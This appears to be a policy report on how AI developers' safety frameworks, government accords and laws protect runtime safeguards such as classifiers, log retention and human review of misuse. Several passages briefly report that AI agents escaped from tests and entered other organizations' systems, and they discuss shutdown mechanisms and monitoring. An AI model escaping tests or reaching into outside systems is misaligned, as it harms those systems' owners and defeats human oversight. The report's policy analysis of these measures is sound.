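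The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "high" capability in any of these areas until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal group of safety staff reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in that version and now handles it through its ordinary usage rules.

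Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, the company prepares a safety case before it publicly releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both companies describe the result their safeguards should achieve and leave themselves free to choose the methods.

### Clauses about rivals

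All three companies have left themselves some room to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI is the most direct, saying it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says more generally that following its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

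Anthropic's conditions apply mainly to future models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay releases until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will match them. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

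Such conditions have a sensible argument behind them. Suppose two providers each earn $10 million a month when both keep a safeguard that annoys customers. If one drops it, that company earns $12 million and the other earns $7 million. If both drop it, each earns $9 million. Each company earns more by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does, but when both drop it they earn less than if both had kept it.

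A promise to keep the safeguard for as long as the rival does can solve this problem. A company that drops its safeguard earns an extra $2 million a month until the rival notices and does the same. After that, it earns $1 million a month less than it did before it dropped the safeguard. If the rival notices within a month, the lower profits cancel out the gain within two more months. If the rival takes a year to notice, the company gains $24 million, which takes another two years of lower profits to cancel out.

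Conditional promises work only if companies can see each other's safeguards, and they mostly can't see runtime safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which of its conditions apply. Retention policies are an exception, because providers have to tell customers about them. When OpenAI advertised zero retention in August 2026, the policy was public the same day. If OpenAI had instead halved its sample of reviewed conversations, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

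### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was stronger and simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels." GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

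Version 3.0 split this promise into a list of what Anthropic plans to do itself and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might become more dangerous. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

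Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. He expects the new policy to influence the company somewhat but sees flexibility as its basic design principle. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right, but any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing more to hold Anthropic to.

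In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months describing its safeguards. It must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The public learned through this reporting that Anthropic had run contractor chats without its weapons filters, but only about four months after the lapse had ended.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments." It hopes that making the goals public will protect work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." Some of the goals are easy to meet. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), one goal was only to finish the internal report on data retention, so the company met it before changing any of the rules.

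Outside checks on Anthropic's current policy are limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not how good the safeguards are. Anthropic must have outside experts examine the substance of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. If staff report a serious breach and the company confirms it, Anthropic must tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public. The company has promised not to use contracts to stop employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

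### Who can overrule the managers?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not one designed for AI safety.

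The Trust gained specific powers over safety in April 2026. It can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust and the board must also approve any risk report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. But the board decides on changes to the policy itself and only has to consult the Trust.

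Founder control protects the safeguards from shareholders who want higher profits, but not from the founders themselves, who have a growing company to run and large computing bills to pay. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in its share-offering documents. A company might do this to reassure investors without changing its plans, but doing so gives investors grounds to complain if the costs turn out to be high.

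A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to safeguards or stop a release. In safety decisions, the company's directors are supposed to consider OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree often.

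Google DeepMind has no comparable body above it. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary public company in which two founders hold most of the votes.

Trustees and directors are best placed to stop large, visible decisions, such as releasing a dangerous model. The changes most likely to weaken runtime safeguards are smaller. A manager might raise a threshold, leave two investigator jobs unfilled, or review 2% of flagged conversations instead of 5%. A board that meets a few times a year would learn of these changes only if someone measured their combined effect and reported it.

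### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them all.

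The accord covers safeguards on deployed models, because companies agreed to monitor their models "during training and deployment" for risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. But much of it concerns what models do by themselves, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and entered other organizations' systems. A company could satisfy that part by watching its own AI agents closely while reviewing few of its customers' conversations. The accord doesn't specifically mention fraud, log storage or human review.

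*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the six companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31 each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the dated commitments don't require anyone to publish the findings.

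The promise of board review is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

Each company also picks its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. Anthropic's scaling policy rules out reviewers whose income comes entirely from Anthropic and similar companies. The White House's list of deadlines has no such condition.

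A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

Still, the accord could make cuts harder. An internal team whose only job is to check controls will notice if a classifier stops working, and a director would find it awkward to ignore an auditor's written warning. But Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so it doesn't cover the monitoring they do when they rent other companies' models to businesses.

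### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories, and others could still join. By the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

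The developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control. They also recognized the importance of "real-time monitoring of emergent capabilities," which means watching for new abilities in a model rather than for users who misuse its existing ones. The signatories mention safeguards directly when discussing people who remove or get around them, but there the developers only "acknowledge" the risk.

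Some of the language is stronger. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, though they don't name any. They also commit to working toward adequate resources and independent oversight inside each company. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

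Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives an idea of how much companies do to meet this kind of pledge. In August 2025, its section on monitoring models after release, which Anthropic links to an earlier G7 code, had one sentence about updating the usage policy and classifiers, followed by a list of ways for outsiders to report problems. Anthropic was doing much more than this at the time, but the pledge didn't require it to say so, and a company that did only what was on the list could have made the same claim.

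| Commitment | Runtime safeguards covered | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Classifiers against chemical and biological weapons; testing for jailbreaks | Company staff; a third party for procedure; outside experts in some cases | A report to the board; telling the public is optional |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse | An internal group and a board committee | No set penalty |
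| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Safeguards on models that reach critical capability levels | Internal reviewers | No set penalty |
| White House accord | Monitoring of models in use, mainly for severe risks | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | No set penalty |
| Paris Call | Shutdown mechanisms; monitoring for new capabilities | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | No set penalty |

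The last column covers only the penalties in the commitments themselves. A company that breaks a commitment may also lose the trust of its staff and customers, and some laws, discussed in the next section, now refer to companies' published frameworks.

### The case for flexible promises

Companies can reasonably defend keeping their promises flexible. If Anthropic had promised in 2025 to keep its original pair of classifiers, it would have been committed to a much more expensive system that was probably no stronger than its replacement. It promised a level of protection instead, so it could develop the cheaper design. Anthropic gives this reason in its current policy, saying that specific lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid."

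Anthropic's early experience with detailed rules supports this. The first version of its policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 the company admitted to finishing one round three days late, a technical breach that harmed nobody, and said that the extra time had made the tests better. The three-month rule had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well, which probably made the work worse, so the company changed the interval to six months.

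But a company can use flexibility to save money as easily as to improve a design. When it replaces a safeguard and says the new one is "at least as robust", outsiders can't easily tell which it has done unless it also publishes how it measures robustness. Anthropic has shown it can write a promise that is both flexible and checkable. For more advanced models, it plans to improve its own testers until they find more potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established reward programs combined. Its engineers can use any method, and comparing the two groups' results will show whether they have succeeded.

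## Which laws could protect runtime safeguards?

A company can't rewrite a law whenever it likes, as it can its own safety policy. Laws on deployed AI models are new, and regulators have barely used them. Regulators have more experience with social platforms, which in Europe have had to publish figures on their moderators since 2023.

### Europe's law for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess how their services might cause serious harm, take steps to reduce the risks, and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

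At least every six months, these platforms must also publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, under a rule reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*. They must describe the moderators' qualifications and training too, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains.

A breakdown by language can show cuts that aren't visible in the total. TikTok's EU moderation staff grew from 6,287 in late 2023 to 6,354 in the first half of 2024. But Kroet (2024) reports that the company had fewer moderators for English, French and German, and more who weren't assigned to a language. It had none for Maltese or Irish.

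X's reports showed a larger cut. In May 2024 the Commission said that X had almost 20% fewer moderators than in its previous report and had cut its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. It ordered X to provide more details. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, not for the cut in moderation but for misleading verification badges, a poor ad archive and obstacles to outside research.

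The Act has made cuts public but has not clearly stopped any. TikTok announced its 2026 job cuts in Dublin, and Meta began replacing contractors with AI, while both companies were subject to it. The Act sets no minimum number of moderators, so the Commission would have to prove that a cut left a serious risk unaddressed. Some companies may have kept moderators because reporting that they had none would look bad, but there is no record of cuts that companies decided against. The risk of embarrassment is evidently not always enough. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six platforms and finds that the smaller ones left millions of EU users without a moderator for their national language.

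Staff numbers also become less informative as software does more of the moderation. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, counted 716,246 hate speech removals on Instagram in one reporting period, 89% of them automatic. Platforms must explain each removal in a public database, and *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analyzed 439 million of these explanations. But the database covers only posts that a platform acted on, so researchers can't use it to count the posts the platform missed.

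For the first few years, platforms' transparency reports were hard to compare because their formats differed. Platforms began using a common template in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to regulating staffing itself. In its codes, the regulator Ofcom tells large platforms to give their moderation teams enough resources to carry out the company's policies and meet its performance targets. A platform could satisfy this by setting easy targets. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament wrote the 2023 law for search engines and services where users see one another's posts, so the law largely left out private conversations with a chatbot.

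Australia's regulator, eSafety, can order a company to answer questions about safety. X disclosed in response to such an order that it had cut its safety engineers by 80% and had no full-time staff dedicated to hateful conduct anywhere in the world. eSafety published these answers in January 2024, more than a year after the layoffs, so they came too late to prevent the cuts.

The penalties were small. X received only a formal notice that it had failed to comply for its incomplete answers about hate. eSafety fined it A$610,500 (about US$390,000) for failing to comply with an earlier order about child sexual abuse. X didn't pay and challenged the fine in court. The fine was less than the annual cost of three of X's safety workers, at the $150,000 each assumed earlier.

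### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. By default, a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties continue after launch and cover risks that come from how people use the model. A company that let its weapons classifier get worse could therefore break the law, although the Act sets no standard for how good a classifier must be.

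A Code of Practice fills in some of the details. Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that signing is voluntary and that providers can use the Code to show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. The Code's safety chapter lists filters on prompts and answers among the possible safeguards, and calls for companies to give their safety teams enough people, money and computing power. The chapter concentrates on four dangers, which do not include ordinary fraud: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation.

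The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers make it the best-equipped regulator to check a runtime safeguard, because it doesn't have to rely on the company's description.

The Commission's first cases may not test that power. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. These would concern AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organizations, not customers who misused a model. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers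 these incidents.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act limits fines to 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast that its limit depends heavily on when it is fined. In December 2026, the limit would be about $138 million, based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. A month later, it would be based on 2026 revenue and could reach $1 billion or more. OpenAI's limit in 2026 is about $390 million.

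### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed similar laws for "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires each company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars companies from making materially false statements about how they carry out the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

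The California law legally binds a company to the promises in its framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the framework vague. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for this law and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most misuse. It covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. Help with a biological weapon can qualify, but a cyberattack or theft counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude Code might fall outside the definition because people were directing it. A thousand separate frauds of $10,000 each would certainly fall outside it.

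A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can weaken a promise before announcing the change. If it raises a classifier's threshold or reads fewer flagged conversations without changing the framework, it may not have to announce anything.

The law protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who maintains a weapons classifier would probably qualify, but a reviewer who handles only romance scams probably wouldn't.

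The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An earlier version would have done more to protect runtime safeguards. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required companies to report a "critical failure of any technical or organizational controls" that suggested a risk of critical harm. Under that version, Anthropic might have had to report that its weapons filters were off for contractors' chats. In the final version, a control failure that doesn't cause severe harm usually isn't reportable. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says lawmakers scaled the bill back after pressure from the technology industry.

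New York's regulators could restore some of this without a new law. The office that runs the program may add reporting requirements that improve safety and transparency, so it could ask companies to report when they weaken a safeguard. It charges its costs to the companies it regulates, so it can grow without relying on the state budget. But it only made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

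Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's lawmakers considered annual audits from 2030 but dropped them, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, has stronger conditions for audits than the White House accord. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

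But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its safeguards work well. If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", a company that reviews one flag in a thousand might pass.

All three laws cover companies that train models. A business that only hosts other companies' open-weight models has no duties under them, however large it is. A cloud company that also trains frontier models must write a framework for its own models, but not for the ones it rents out on behalf of other developers.

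The last column of this table shows how long Anthropic took to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

| Law | Starts | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of the previous year's revenue or €15 million | 18 hours, for a fine in 2026 |
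| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 |

The state fines are too small to change a decision based only on money. In the earlier example of a large chatbot, reading only 1% of flagged conversations saved about $600 million a year. A company would have to commit 600 violations in California to be fined that much. The laws may still influence managers who don't want a public lawsuit from an attorney general, particularly at a company that has just sold shares to the public.

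### False claims about safety

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company of almost any size that deceives its customers, including about everyday misuse such as fraud. In 2024 it accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI-assisted security scanners detect weapons. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

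The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Twitter accepted an order in 2011 over its claims about data security, and paid $150 million in 2022 for violating it.

An AI company that falsely said its classifiers checked all traffic would be an obvious target for a law against deception. But if the company still checked all traffic and raised the classifiers' thresholds so that they flagged less, its statement would remain true. A company can also avoid making false statements by saying less about its safeguards, so a ban on deception works best alongside a duty to disclose specific information.

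### Five kinds of rule

Lawmakers who wanted to protect runtime safeguards more directly could choose among several approaches.

| Rule | What it protects best | How a company could comply only on paper | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish spending and staffing | Human review and investigations | Count other employees as safety staff | Low |
| Give notice when a safeguard gets weaker | Classifier thresholds and the share of flags reviewed | Make many cuts, each too small to report | Moderate, because it must test every change |
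| Meet a minimum standard in outside tests | Classifiers | Prepare for the test instead of real attacks | High, unless the regulator pays |
| Keep logs for a minimum period | Abuse monitoring | Store logs that nobody searches | Low for storage, higher for security and legal advice |
| Pay for harm | Safeguards against harm that victims can trace | Shift the risk to customers by contract | Insurance, or bankruptcy after one large claim |

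### Publishing the numbers

A staffing rule needs to require separate figures for each job, because X's total staffing figure did not show how many engineers it had lost. An AI company should at least have to count reviewers, investigators and classifier engineers separately. A small host could report these counts on a one-page form.

Spending is harder to interpret, because a better safeguard can cost less. In a spending report, Anthropic's switch to more efficient weapons classifiers would look like a cut of about 95%. It would be more useful to report the share of flags that a person reads and the typical wait for review, because a company can't easily improve these figures without doing more work.

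Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to disclose token figures. They propose this to protect investors rather than to improve safety, but the figures would also help outsiders interpret a safeguards budget. Their proposal includes a common definition of a token. Without one, a company could change its software so that the same text counts as 30% more tokens, and its safeguards spending per token would fall by 23% even if nothing else changed.

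More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A useful report would therefore separate traffic that the developer monitors from traffic that a cloud partner monitors. The proposal would also do little about small private hosts, because it relies on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which mainly regulates companies that sell shares to the public.

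### Notice of a weaker safeguard

A law that requires companies to give notice when they weaken a safeguard must define "weaker". One way is to have each company keep a fixed set of harmful test requests and report any change that lowers the share its safeguards catch by five percentage points or more.

A company could get around this limit by lowering its detection rate in small steps. If its classifier catches 90% and the company makes three cuts of four points each, the rate falls to 78% without any single cut reaching the limit. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last rate the company reported. The second cut would then bring the total drop to eight points and require a notice.

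The company should also report how many harmless requests it blocks. With both figures, a regulator could tell a more accurate classifier from a more lenient one. Outsiders couldn't do this when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026.

If companies published every notice of a safeguard change immediately, attackers could use the notices to choose their next targets. A company could instead tell the regulator in confidence and publish the change later, perhaps after 90 days. Even delayed publication would help companies whose promises depend on what their rivals do.

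### A minimum standard and an outside test

A test with 400 harmful requests can usually show whether an ordinary fraud classifier has got worse. If the classifier should catch 90% of them, it will miss about 40, and chance will rarely push that above 52. If it now catches only 85%, it will miss about 60. Weapons classifiers fail so rarely that a similar test would need many more requests, or testers who can see the classifier's scores as well as what it blocks.

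A company could pass a fixed test by training its classifier on the test's requests, so the tester needs new requests each time. The company could also pass by blocking almost everything, but it would lose customers, so the law doesn't need a strict limit on false positives.

Choosing the minimum is harder, because a standard based on the best systems of 2025 would soon be out of date. Regulators could set a minimum catch rate for each kind of harm and raise it as the technology improves, but there is no agreed starting rate for fraud.

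The cost of testing would burden small hosts more than large companies. Suppose one round costs $300,000. Anthropic earned that much in less than three minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be 10% of annual revenue for a host with sales of $3 million. A regulator could run the tests itself and charge companies in proportion to their revenue, much as New York plans to divide its office's costs. Small hosts could also use a classifier that had already passed.

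### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

If Anthropic stored logs and OpenAI didn't, some customers might switch to OpenAI. A legal minimum for storing logs that applied to both companies would give customers less reason to switch, although some might run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Such a law would conflict with the principles of European data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it afterwards. It doesn't ban safety logs, since a company can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing misuse. But the company must be able to justify how long it keeps them, and people can ask it to erase their data. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act, so a cautious company may worry more about storing too much data than about monitoring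 too little.

A law that required storage would give companies a firmer legal basis and could override requests to erase data, but it might not survive in court. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court objected that the directive covered people with no link to crime and put too few limits on access. A law that required companies to store prompts could intrude further, because the directive excluded the content of messages and prompts can contain medical histories, legal advice and confessions.

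A narrower rule would have a better chance. It could cover only the most capable models, require logs to be kept for 30 days, and bar police from seeing them without a court order. It could also let businesses hold their own logs, as Anthropic's new system does, provided that they can't secretly delete them. The AI Act already takes a cautious approach to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. Once its rules for these systems apply, companies must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, require otherwise.

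A retention law should also require companies to search the logs, for instance by running a monitor over a minimum share of accounts. A small host's main expense would be protecting the stored private conversations from theft. Hosts that attract customers by promising to store nothing might lose those customers.

### Paying for harm

Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which knows more about them than a regulator does. In the threshold model described earlier, liability raises the expected cost of keeping an abusive customer, so the company bans customers at a lower level of suspicion. It works best when victims can trace the harm to a model, such as when police identify an attacker who planned the violence in a chat. It does little about scam emails when nobody knows an AI wrote them.

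The state laws create little liability of this kind. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and that only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under that state's law. Victims can still sue under older laws, as families have done over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. New York's law preserves developers' right to argue that somebody else caused the harm.

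EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. The rules cover death, injury, property damage and lost data, but they exclude most losses from fraud.

Liability can also discourage a company from keeping logs. Suppose a victim claims $1 million and has a 50% chance of winning if the logged conversations are available, but only a 10% chance if they aren't. Storing them raises the company's expected cost from $100,000 to $500,000. The new EU rules partly correct this by letting a court order a company to hand over evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. That helps less when the company never stored the conversations, so liability would work better with a duty to keep them.

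Small firms create a different problem. A host with $2 million in assets can pay at most $2 million in damages, whether its carelessness causes $5 million of harm or $500 million, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Governments could require such firms to carry insurance, as they do for drivers, if enough insurers were willing to sell it.
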